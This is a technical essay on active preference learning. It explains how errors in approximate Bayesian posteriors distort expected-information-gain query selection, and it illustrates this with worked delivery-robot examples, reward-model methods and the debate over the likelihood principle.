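# How posterior approximation error distorts active query selection

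## Choosing preference questions by expected information gain

Active preference learning methods learn what a person wants by asking them to compare outcomes, with the system choosing which comparisons to ask for. Each question, or query, usually shows the person two outcomes and asks which one they prefer. From the answers, the system builds a reward model, a function that scores outcomes by how much the person would want them. Roboticists use these methods to fit a machine's behaviour to its user, and developers of language models use them to decide which pairs of responses to send to annotators. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical use, in which clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, one pair at a time, until their available time runs out.

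Answers take effort to collect, and a comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021, *APReL*). The number of possible questions grows with the square of the number of items (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*), so ranking a thousand school essays means choosing from 499,500 pairs.

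To pick good questions out of so many, the system needs a measure of its uncertainty. In the Bayesian version of the method, this comes from a probability distribution over reward models, which the system updates after each answer. The system can't compute this distribution exactly for most reward models of practical interest, so it uses an approximation. Errors in the approximation affect the conclusions the system draws from its data, as they would in any statistical problem, but here they also affect which data it collects.

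### The query loop

The system starts with initial beliefs about the reward model and a set of candidate pairs. It scores every pair with a query rule (often called an acquisition function), shows the person the pair with the highest score, records the answer and updates its beliefs. It repeats these steps until the budget of questions runs out or no remaining question seems worth asking.

In pool-based querying, the set of candidate questions is fixed before querying starts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used this approach on simulated robot tasks. Each task had a pool of 150,000 pairs of short movement clips and the limit was 60 questions, so the query rule could select only one candidate in 2,500.

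With language models, the candidates are responses to prompts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026), 30 open-weight models supply the responses, and the current reward model predicts a score and an uncertainty for each. A query rule then selects two responses per prompt, and a judge (a large language model in the paper's experiments) picks the better one. The reward model trains on the enlarged dataset before the next batch. The paper reports results that match or beat those of fixed selection schemes with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Its query rules differ from the one this section describes, but those that use the reward model depend on the same kind of uncertainty estimate.

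### From answers to beliefs

To learn from an answer, the system needs an assumption about how preferences produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the score that the reward model gives to outcome A. The probability that the person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The person's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the person picks at random, and as the gap widens, the choice becomes nearly certain. The noise parameter β sets how quickly this happens. At β = 0 every answer is random, and at very large β the person almost never makes a mistake. If β is 1, a gap of about 2.2 gives a 90% chance of choosing the better option. Zhou and Biyik rescaled the scores and generated their simulated answers with β = 7, which made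 roughly 5–15% of the answers wrong.

The reward model has adjustable parameters, written θ. In a simple robotics model these might be a few weights, one for speed, one for distance from obstacles and so on; in a neural network they are all the connection strengths. The prior is the distribution over θ before any answers come in. Viewed as a function of θ, the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer that the person gave is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

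p(θ | D, Q, y) ∝ P(y | Q, θ) × p(θ | D)

D is the earlier questions and answers, Q is the new query, and y is its answer. Observing y raises the probability of parameter settings that predicted it and lowers the probability of the others. The result is the exact posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model from asking it. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a two-way answer with probability p it equals

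h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is one bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Read literally, the definition of EIG calls for the entropy of the current posterior, minus the average entropy of the posterior after the answer:

EIG(Q) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, Q, D]

This is awkward to compute. The system would need a fresh posterior for each possible answer to each candidate, 300,000 of them for a pool of 150,000 pairs, and would then have to measure the entropy of each in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided the problem by noticing that EIG is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so the two can change places:

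EIG(Q) = H[y | Q, D] − E_θ H[y | Q, θ]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer after averaging the prediction over the posterior. The second is the entropy the answer would still have if the parameters were known, averaged over the same posterior. Both are entropies of a yes-or-no variable, and the system uses the same posterior for every candidate question.

To estimate EIG, the system draws parameter settings from its posterior, computes the answer probabilities under each, and subtracts the average entropy of those distributions from the entropy of their average. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes EIG as doubly intractable in general, but notes that having only a few possible answers removes much of the difficulty. For preference queries, the calculation is therefore easy given the samples, but it is hard to get samples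 that represent the posterior.

The second term keeps the system from choosing questions whose answers would be pure noise. A predicted answer can be 50:50 for two reasons. Half of the plausible reward models may predict A and half B, so the answer will eliminate some of them. Or all of them may predict that the person has no preference and will pick at random, so the answer provides no information about which model is right. The first term is one bit in both cases. The second term is low in the first case but a full bit in the second, where it cancels the first term. Houlsby and colleagues discuss earlier demonstrations in which a rule without the second term repeatedly selected points from the noisiest regions of the data.

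Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a similar fault in volume removal, a rule then popular in robotics that favours questions whose answers would rule out the most hypotheses. They proved that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score under that rule. Even when the options differ, the questions can be useless. For example, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask its user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. That question splits the range in half, but no one could answer it reliably. Under EIG, identical options score zero, the minimum. Users in the study also found the EIG questions easier to answer.

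EIG is still widely used. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to select a robot's preference queries, and Zhou and Biyik compared it with two other rules, one based on disagreement among sampled models and one based only on the entropy of the predicted answer. They tested all three rules with five posterior approximations, and EIG was the only one that did at least about as well as random questioning with all five.

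The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard and impractical for all but tiny problems. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a greedy sequence can gather any chosen fraction below 1 of the best sequence's information if it is allowed somewhat more questions. Their theorem assumes a finite set of queries and no error from sampling the posterior, so the guarantee does not cover a bad approximation.

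### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose a delivery robot has only two candidate reward models. The user cares mostly about speed in the first and mostly about keeping clear of furniture in the second. The robot assigns each model a probability of 0.5. One query asks whether the user prefers a fast route that passes close to a table over a slow route that stays well away from it. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. Another query compares two routes that have equal reward under each model, so the answer is "yes" with probability 0.5 in either case.

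For the first query, the predicted chance of "yes" is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given either hypothesis, the answer's entropy is h(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the EIG is the difference, 0.53 bits. Computing the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty directly gives the same figure, because after either answer the robot would assign 90% probability to one hypothesis, and its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47. For the second query, both answer entropies are 1 bit, so the EIG is zero.

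Now suppose the exact posterior is still 50:50, but the robot's faulty approximation puts 99% on the first hypothesis. The robot predicts "yes" with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, which gives an entropy of 0.494 bits. Subtracting 0.469 leaves an expected information gain of 0.025 bits.

| Beliefs | Chance of "yes" under each hypothesis | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy given the hypothesis | EIG (bits) |
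|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50:50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99:1 (wrongly) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.025 |

For the same user and question, the robot now computes an EIG about a twentieth of the correct value. It can't compute an EIG above 0.08 bits for any question, because that is all the uncertainty that beliefs at 99:1 contain. The robot can't detect the mistake from these figures because it computes them from the mistaken beliefs.

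### Why neural reward models have no tractable posterior

With two hypotheses, the system computes the exact posterior by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total. When the parameters are continuous, the total becomes an integral over every possible setting, and with a Bradley–Terry likelihood that integral generally has no closed form. Even in the simple model used by Jayasinghe and colleagues, where each essay has a single strength with a Gaussian prior, the logistic likelihood does not combine with the prior into any standard distribution. They add auxiliary variables that let a sampler proceed in Gaussian steps. Summing over a grid works for two or three parameters, but ten grid points for each of ten parameters make ten billion combinations.

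The posterior is much harder to approximate for neural networks. The small ones that Zhou and Biyik use have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A Gaussian distribution over just these weights, with all their correlations, needs a matrix of nearly 17 million entries. A Gaussian is also the wrong shape, because the posterior has many separate peaks. Some peaks are harmless duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every score unchanged. Others correspond to reward models that fit the answers so far but disagree about new pairs, and a query rule needs to account for these. According to *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the number of dimensions and the duplication make thorough sampling extremely compute-intensive and still incomplete. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that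 follows gradients to make long moves, is the accepted standard of accuracy, but *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls it highly impractical to run.

### The usual substitutes

An approximate posterior is the tractable distribution or set of samples that the system uses in place of the exact posterior. Five kinds are common.

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. It chooses a family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, *Variational Inference*, 2016). The mean-field family is the most popular. It gives each parameter an independent distribution, so it cannot represent correlations between parameters (*Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum*, 2023).

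Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes through the same network give different scores, and the spread of those scores is used as a measure of uncertainty. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists Monte Carlo dropout as a form of approximate Bayesian inference, though the quality of the approximation is disputed.

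The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the most probable parameter setting, matching the posterior's curvature there and ignoring any other peaks. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses it for its speed. For language models, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies it only to a final linear layer and simplifies the curvature so that updating it after each answer takes little compute.

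An ensemble is a set of networks with different random starting points, trained on the same answers, sometimes with resampling. The system treats each network as a draw from the posterior, which works only to the extent that the networks' predictions differ where the posterior is uncertain. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the main approach for reward models of language models, often in a form that uses less compute because the members share one large network and differ only in small added parts.

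Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through parameter space and keeps the settings it visits as samples. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Particle methods instead keep a fixed number of settings and move them together towards the posterior. Markov chains can take too long to converge for a neural network, so practitioners often sample only the last layer. Even that took about 780 minutes in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, compared with 12 minutes for their own method, which keeps a Gaussian over 200 directions in parameter space.

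No posterior approximation is best everywhere. *RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and found that their ranking changed with model size, dataset and starting network. The choice of approximation also affects how much EIG helps. Zhou and Biyik scored how quickly each method's predictions improved over the 60 questions, first with random questions and then with questions selected by EIG. Selection raised the score by 0.12 with an ensemble, 0.04 with Laplace and 0.03 with last-layer sampling. With dropout, the score fell by 0.02, a difference well within chance. The answers were simulated, and the size of a gain depends partly on how well a method learns from a good question. Still, only the posterior differed between methods, since the query rule and the pools were the same throughout.

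## Why an exact posterior under a correct model is not misled by its own choices

A system that chooses its own questions collects an unrepresentative set of answers. EIG favours pairs on which the plausible reward models disagree, so comparisons that everyone would answer the same way hardly appear in the data. A short proof shows that this does no harm if the system has the right model and computes its posterior exactly, although in most of statistics unrepresentative data would be a reason to distrust the conclusions.

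### How the query choices cancel

Suppose the system has asked T queries. Write Q_t for the query in round t, y_t for the answer, and D_{t−1} for everything on record before that round. The query rule picks Q_t with probability π(Q_t | D_{t−1}). If the rule always takes the highest-scoring pair, this probability is 1 for that pair and 0 for the rest. The person then gives answer y_t with probability P(y_t | Q_t, θ). Multiplying everything together gives the joint probability of the parameters, queries and answers:

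p(θ, Q_1, y_1, …, Q_T, y_T) = p(θ) × ∏ π(Q_t | D_{t−1}) × ∏ P(y_t | Q_t, θ)

To get the posterior, divide this by its own integral over θ. The parameters appear in the prior and in the answer probabilities but nowhere in π, so the π factors come out of the integral and cancel:

p(θ | D_T) = p(θ) ∏ P(y_t | Q_t, θ) / ∫ p(θ′) ∏ P(y_t | Q_t, θ′) dθ′

The system would have reached this same posterior if someone had fixed the same questions in advance and the person had given the same answers. A decision to stop asking is also based on the record, so it cancels in the same way.

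Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, proved a version of this for clinical trials that adapt as results come in. Their proof requires that the answer not depend on earlier rounds, given the current question and the parameters, and that the choice of question not depend on the parameters, given the record so far.

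The system also cannot pick a question that it expects to push its beliefs in a particular direction, because the posterior, averaged over the possible answers, equals the prior. In the delivery robot example, the probability of the "speed" model moves from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that people cannot look into a question in a way that they expect to favour one answer either.

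### What the derivation assumes

The choice of queries may depend only on recorded data. An approximate posterior meets this condition because the system computes it from the recorded answers and perhaps some random numbers. The probability of choosing a question therefore cancels from the exact posterior, even if the question was chosen badly. The posterior can be distorted when information about the person's preferences affects which data are kept but isn't itself recorded. Kristensen and Parner give the example of a study that collects all its data, finds the point where the running average peaked, and discards everything after it. The remaining data look like those of a study that stopped early, but the stopping point depends on the missing data. A preference system could create a similar selection effect by deleting the questions a user skipped, if users tend to skip questions whose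 answers would embarrass them. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki define a collection process as ignorable if knowing which data it collected adds nothing to the posterior. If the process isn't ignorable, the model has to include it.

The likelihood also has to be correct. If a person's answers don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, or drift as the person gets tired, no parameter setting fits them exactly. The setting that fits best then depends on which questions the system asked, so the system's choices can affect its conclusions no matter how many answers it collects.

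Exact computation matters because the size of an approximation error depends on the data. A Laplace approximation may be accurate after one list of questions and inaccurate after another that leaves the posterior with two separate peaks. The query rule π then influences the conclusions through the error, even though π no longer appears in the formula. The error can also affect which question the rule chooses next.

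Finally, anyone who uses the data later must also do correct Bayesian inference. Many people will instead train a reward model by minimising its average loss on the recorded answers, and the effect of selection does not cancel out of an average. Suppose a reward model mispredicts 5% of answers on easy pairs and 40% on hard ones, and 90% of all pairs are easy. Its true error rate is 8.5%. If the query rule picks hard pairs half the time, the error rate on the collected data is 22.5%. This discrepancy is called active learning bias, and correction weights can remove it. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related failure, in which conventional significance tests and confidence intervals go wrong on data that an optimiser collected mostly from promising regions. It derives versions that account for how the optimiser chose the data.

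### The dispute over the likelihood principle

*Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) gives the classic argument in active learning that selecting data does not mislead inference. MacKay acknowledged that selective sampling skews the data but dismissed the worry by appealing to the likelihood principle, which Allan Birnbaum analysed in 1962. The principle holds that, given the model, the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about the parameters. The query probabilities only multiply that function by a constant, so on this view they are irrelevant.

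In a small simulation by Kristensen and Parner, two investigators record the same ten measurements of a quantity whose true value is 2. Investigator A always intended to take ten. Investigator B would have stopped after five if their average had exceeded 1, but it was 0.77, so B continued, and the average of all ten was 0.88. With the same prior, both get a Bayesian estimate of 0.89. A frequentist, who judges a method by how it performs over many repetitions, would raise B's estimate to 1.2, because studies that continue past such a check give low estimates on average.

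The Bayesian agreement depends on assuming that B's threshold carried no information about the quantity. Kristensen and Parner also tried a prior in which thresholds tend to lie half a unit below the true value, as might happen if designers knew something about what they were measuring. B's estimate rose to 1.62, and A's stayed at 0.89.

A similar puzzle arises when someone looks at the results before deciding what to estimate, for example the reward of whichever outcome scored highest. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) discusses why classical statistics requires a correction for this selection and Bayesian inference does not. According to Kristensen and Parner, the studies of this paradox agree that Bayesian inference's apparent immunity to selection comes from priors that treat the quantities as independent.

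Critics object that the principle rules out useful safeguards. *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015) argues that error rates depend on data that might have appeared but didn't, so anyone who accepts the principle loses the direct ways of allowing for biased selection. Robins and Ritov gave a counterexample, discussed in *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), in which coin flips with known probabilities decide which outcomes an investigator sees. A Bayesian who follows the principle ignores those probabilities, yet an estimator that uses them as weights can be much more reliable when the outcomes depend on a great many variables.

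Part of the disagreement is about what "not misled" means. A 95% Bayesian interval contains the truth 95% of the time on average over parameter values drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each value. Du, Nair and Janson (2025) proved in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* that, for several kinds of adaptive data collection, the influence of the prior fades as the data accumulate. Even so, the intervals can fall short of their stated coverage for particular true values. This happens, however long the experiment runs, when two options are equally good and each is chosen with probability equal to its current posterior probability of being the better one.

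The dispute continues. *Science as Social Choice* (2026), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, presents the thesis that orthodox rational choice theory for individuals never requires anyone to randomise a survey or experiment, and often forbids it.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, reply to MacKay that the principle is controversial and that, even if one accepts the principle, his argument needs a well-specified model. They regard the bias as clearly a problem for people who train models by minimising average loss. They also cite Lowell and colleagues' observation that datasets often outlast the algorithms that selected them, so whoever collects the data can't know what kind of inference others will run on it.

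Rainforth and colleagues concede more to MacKay. They write that, in theory, the likelihood principle protects a later Bayesian analysis whose own model is correct, even if the model that chose the questions was wrong. In practice, however, the later model is usually wrong too, and many users work with crude approximations or train by non-Bayesian methods. MacKay anticipated the problem of a wrong model, writing in the abstract that all of the paper's selection criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness". The practical objection seems decisive for neural reward models, since nobody computes the exact posterior that the theorem is about.

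### Three errors that are easy to confuse

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) describes approximate inference as "the only kind anybody does". Practitioners restrict the set of models they consider, then approximate inference within that set. These are two separate departures from the ideal, and estimating EIG adds a third.

The robot in the earlier example made a posterior approximation error, because its posterior was 99:1 when the exact posterior for the same model was 50:50. Misspecification is a different error, which would occur if the user mostly wanted a quiet robot and neither of the robot's two reward models included noise. The robot could then compute the exact posterior over those two models and still never learn what the user wants.

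Numerical error in EIG can occur even when the model and the posterior are both correct. The robot estimates EIG from a finite number of parameter samples, so its predicted answer probability is slightly too high or too low. Entropy is a concave function of that probability, so these random errors lower the estimated entropy on average. For the question with a true EIG of 0.53 bits, the estimate averages 0.48 bits with ten samples from the correct 50:50 posterior. With a thousand samples, the average shortfall is less than 0.001 bits.

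Drawing more samples reduces only the numerical error. If the samples come from the faulty 99:1 posterior, the estimate converges to the wrong value, 0.025. A better inference method would correct that, but it can't add a reward model that is missing from the hypothesis space. These errors often occur together in real systems. An ensemble of five networks gives a noisy estimate because five is a small sample, and a distorted one if all five lie near the same peak of the posterior.

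### When a crude posterior only picks the questions

Most systems use the same approximate posterior to choose questions and to draw conclusions, so it is hard to tell which of the two an error has harmed. We can separate them by imagining that a crude posterior chooses every question and a statistician then computes the exact posterior from the full record under the correct model.

In a variant of the example, the robot's model includes a third possibility, that the user cares mostly about quiet, which is in fact true. All three possibilities are equally likely at the start. The crude posterior misses the new one, as a sampler can miss a peak, so it gives quiet a probability of zero and gives speed and furniture one half each.

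The robot can ask the earlier question about the fast route past the table, or ask whether the user would accept a louder motor for a slightly better route. For the table question, the probability of "yes" is 0.9 under the speed model, 0.1 under the furniture model, and 0.5 under the quiet model, since a user who wants quiet has no view on it. For the motor question, it is 0.9 under both the speed and furniture models and 0.1 under the quiet model. The crude posterior contains only the speed and furniture models, which give the same probability of "yes" to the motor question, so that question has an EIG of zero and the robot keeps asking about the table.

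Suppose that after ten rounds the user has said "yes" five times and "no" five times. The robot's posterior is still 50:50 between speed and furniture, so it would ask about the table again. The statistician, with the same ten answers, puts the probability of quiet at 98.8%, because under each of the other models half the answers must be mistakes. The robot's poor choices wasted questions, since two motor questions, both answered "no", would have brought the probability to 97.6%. But those choices didn't bias the statistician's result. If users came from the prior, quiet would be the truth in 98.8% of the cases where the statistician reached that figure.

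The outcome changes if users who want quiet and users who want speed both have a 0.9 chance of answering "yes" to the table question. Suppose the ten answers are now nine "yes" and one "no".

| How a user who wants quiet answers the table question | Ten answers | Robot's posterior (speed / furniture / quiet) | Statistician's exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" half the time | 5 yes, 5 no | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.6% / 0.6% / 98.8% |
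| "Yes" 90% of the time | 9 yes, 1 no | 100% / 0% / 0% | 50% / 0% / 50% |

The statistician can rule out furniture but can't tell speed from quiet. More table questions wouldn't help, because the answers would leave the relative probabilities of speed and quiet where the prior put them. The theorems of Du and colleagues exclude this situation by requiring that information keep growing about every combination of parameters, including the one the data cover least. The statistician's posterior still accurately describes what the answers leave open, and it shows that the motor question is the one to ask next. The robot has no reason to ask that question because it is practically certain that the user wants speed.

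Exact inference at the end would not have helped if quiet had been missing from the model. A statistician restricted to speed and furniture would report 50:50 from the five "yes" and five "no" answers, just as the robot did. The robot's posterior is the same whether the approximation lost the right reward model or the designers never included it, so we can't tell from the posterior which happened.

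If the model is sound, a system can use a fast, rough posterior to choose each question while the person waits, then, as a precaution, run a slower, more accurate method once on the complete record. This would correct the conclusions as far as the more accurate method allows, but it could not recover answers to questions the system never asked.

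## How approximate posteriors misjudge which question is informative

An approximate posterior can give every query the wrong expected information gain (EIG) and still lead the system to the right question, because the system picks the query with the highest EIG, whatever its exact value. A system makes a level error when it misjudges how informative all the queries are, and a ranking error when it misjudges which query is more informative. For example, a system that computes a tenth of the correct EIG for every query makes a large level error but no ranking error. It asks the same question as a system with the exact posterior, though it may stop too early if it uses an EIG threshold to decide when to stop.

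Some ranking errors lose much more information than others. Choosing a query worth 0.49 bits over one worth 0.50 loses only 0.01 bits, while choosing one worth 0.05 bits loses 0.45. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Bayesian decisions in general. It evaluates an approximation by the decisions that follow from it, since only some posterior errors change the chosen action in a way that causes substantial loss.

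### When a posterior that is too narrow keeps the right order

The difference between the two errors is easiest to see if the person answers with a number, for example by marking on a scale how much better one outcome is than the other. Let the vector x hold the differences between the two outcomes' features, and let θ hold the reward weights. The answer is xᵀθ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the posterior over θ is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, then xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted score gap. For this model, Pinsler, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation*, give the EIG as

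EIG(x) = ½ ln(1 + xᵀΣx / σ²)

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An answer here can carry more than one bit because it is a number.

A query's EIG increases with xᵀΣx. If an approximation replaces Σ with cΣ, for some constant c below 1, every query's variance shrinks by the same factor. Every EIG falls but the ranking stays the same, so the system still picks the best query even though it is overconfident in all directions.

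This holds for a single choice, but the order of queries can go wrong later if the system builds each new posterior on the last one. Suppose two independent weights have exact variances of 1 and 0.45, and each query measures one of them with noise variance 1. With the exact posterior, the system measures the first weight twice, which reduces its variance to 0.33, and then moves to the second. If the system instead starts with a tenth of those variances, 0.1 and 0.045, it makes the same first choice. But the smaller variances make each answer change the posterior less, so the system measures the first weight 13 times before moving to the second. Recomputing the exact posterior from the full record each round, and then shrinking its variances by the same factor, would avoid this.

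### What happens when the approximation drops a correlation

Suppose two reward weights each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise variance is 1. A posterior like this can arise when earlier questions traded one weight against the other, and the answers showed that the weights are nearly equal but gave little information about how large they are. A query on the sum of the weights has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 and an EIG of 0.78 nats. A query on their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 and an EIG of 0.09 nats, so the system should ask about the sum.

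Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. To find the variances it chooses, we need the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The determinant of the covariance matrix is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the precision matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Both diagonal entries are 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Write s₁ and s₂ for the variances in the approximation. The part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that depends on them is

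½ (5.26 s₁ + 5.26 s₂ − ln s₁ − ln s₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to each variance to zero gives s₁ = s₂ = 1/5.26 = 0.19. This is the variance one weight would have if the other were known. Since the approximation has no correlation, both the sum and the difference now have variance 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 and an EIG of 0.16 nats, so the system scores the two queries equally.

| Posterior | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | EIG of sum (nats) | EIG of difference (nats) |
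|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Exact covariance × 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Correct variances, no correlation | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under uniform shrinkage, the sum query scores as low as it does under mean-field inference, but it still scores well above the difference query. In the last row, each weight has its correct variance, yet the two queries still tie. The tie therefore comes from the missing correlation, and widening the posterior would not remove it.

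Mean-field inference here underestimates the variance of the sum by a factor of ten and overestimates the variance of the difference by a factor of almost two. It gets each weight's mean exactly right, so the system's best guesses would look fine in an accuracy test.

When the two queries tie, the system has an even chance of asking the better one. But suppose the pool has a slightly stronger version of the difference query, with features 10% larger. Mean-field inference gives it a variance of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for the sum, so the system picks a query that provides 0.11 nats of information over one that provides 0.78. Each answer about the difference lowers the approximate variance of both weights equally, so the system keeps choosing the stronger difference query for as long as it may repeat it. After ten such answers, the approximate variance of the sum has dropped from 0.38 to 0.12,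 but the exact variance is still 3.8 because none of the answers concerned the sum.

### Why yes-or-no answers are less forgiving

Preference queries usually ask for a choice, and in that case even uniform shrinkage can change how the queries rank. With a numerical answer and constant noise, the EIG depends only on the variance of the score gap. With a yes-or-no answer, it also depends on the average gap, because that determines how close the prediction is to 50:50. Pinsler and colleagues show the same dependence in a related query score for a yes-or-no model, which depends on both the posterior mean and the covariance.

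In one example, two reward models are equally likely and the Bradley–Terry noise parameter is 1. On query A, the models give score gaps of −1 and +1. On query B, they give gaps of 0 and 10, so one predicts a 50% chance of "yes" and the other a near-certain "yes". The EIG is 0.16 bits for A and 0.31 bits for B.

Moving the two models towards their average until every variance is a tenth of its correct value changes the gaps on A to −0.32 and +0.32, and those on B to 3.4 and 6.6. Both models now give "yes" on B a probability of at least 0.97, so their predictions for B differ little. The EIG falls to 0.018 bits for A and 0.013 bits for B, so the system switches to A.

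For a narrow posterior, the EIG in nats is roughly ½ v p(1 − p), where v is the variance of the gap and p is the predicted chance of "yes". The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p = ½. An overconfident posterior therefore makes the system favour comparisons it expects to be close over ones where it predicts the answer confidently but might be badly wrong.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

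Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to check the correlations by hand, but researchers can compare approximations with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), such comparisons confirm that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the reference posterior, and where they differ matters most for choosing queries.

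Suppose the training data form two separate clusters. A sensible posterior should be confident at the clusters and less confident in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two common approximations often can't represent this pattern. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

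Their Theorem 1 covers mean-field Gaussian approximations. It applies to a line segment that joins two points and either passes through the origin of the input space or crosses a coordinate plane (where one input is zero) at a right angle. At any point on the segment that is closer to the origin, or to that plane, than both ends are, the variance of the network's output is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters placed this way, the approximate variance at such a point between them can't exceed 0.02, even if the exact posterior variance there is 1.

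Theorem 2 covers Monte Carlo dropout that drops hidden units but not inputs. The variance is then a convex function of the input, so no point on a line segment has higher variance than both endpoints.

Both theorems concern what these families of distributions can express, so a better optimiser, regulariser or prior would not help. Theorem 1 also applies to other methods that treat all the weights as independent Gaussians, including the simplest form of the Laplace approximation. The theorems describe a single output, while a preference query depends on the gap between two scores. But the variance of that gap is at most twice the sum of the two scores' variances, so an approximation with too little variance at both outcomes will also make their comparison look uninformative.

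The proof rests on the same lost correlations as the two-weight example. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units plus a constant b. Hold the first layer fixed and write hᵢ(x) for the output of hidden unit i. If the output weights wᵢ are independent, the variance is

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

Each hᵢ(x) is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so it can't have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could cancel most of the variance at the data and leave it high in between. For dropout, the first layer is fixed, so this argument proves Theorem 2. Mean-field approximations also have random first-layer weights, whose contribution isn't convex, so Theorem 1 gives a looser limit.

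An approximation's inability to represent extra variance between clusters of data would do no harm if the exact posterior had none there either, as in Bayesian linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in two dimensions, and compared mean-field inference and dropout with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that allows exact inference in regression with Gaussian noise, and networks of this kind converge to one as their layers become infinitely wide. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both had markedly more variance between the clusters than near them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

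### Why depth does not solve the problem

With two or more hidden layers, the limits on what the approximations can express largely disappear. Foong and colleagues proved that some such network, with either a mean-field or a dropout distribution over its weights, can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function as closely as desired on a bounded region. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the last hidden layer carries the mean, and another carries the square root of the desired variance, which the network multiplies by a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The dropout result holds only if the inputs are never dropped, because dropout that also removes inputs fails to approximate some simple targets at any depth.

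This theorem covers the mean and variance at one input at a time, but not the covariances between outputs, which matter for preference queries. The variance of the score gap between A and B is Var[R(A)] + Var[R(B)] − 2 Cov[R(A), R(B)], so an approximation could match the variance of every individual score and still misjudge comparisons because its covariances are wrong.

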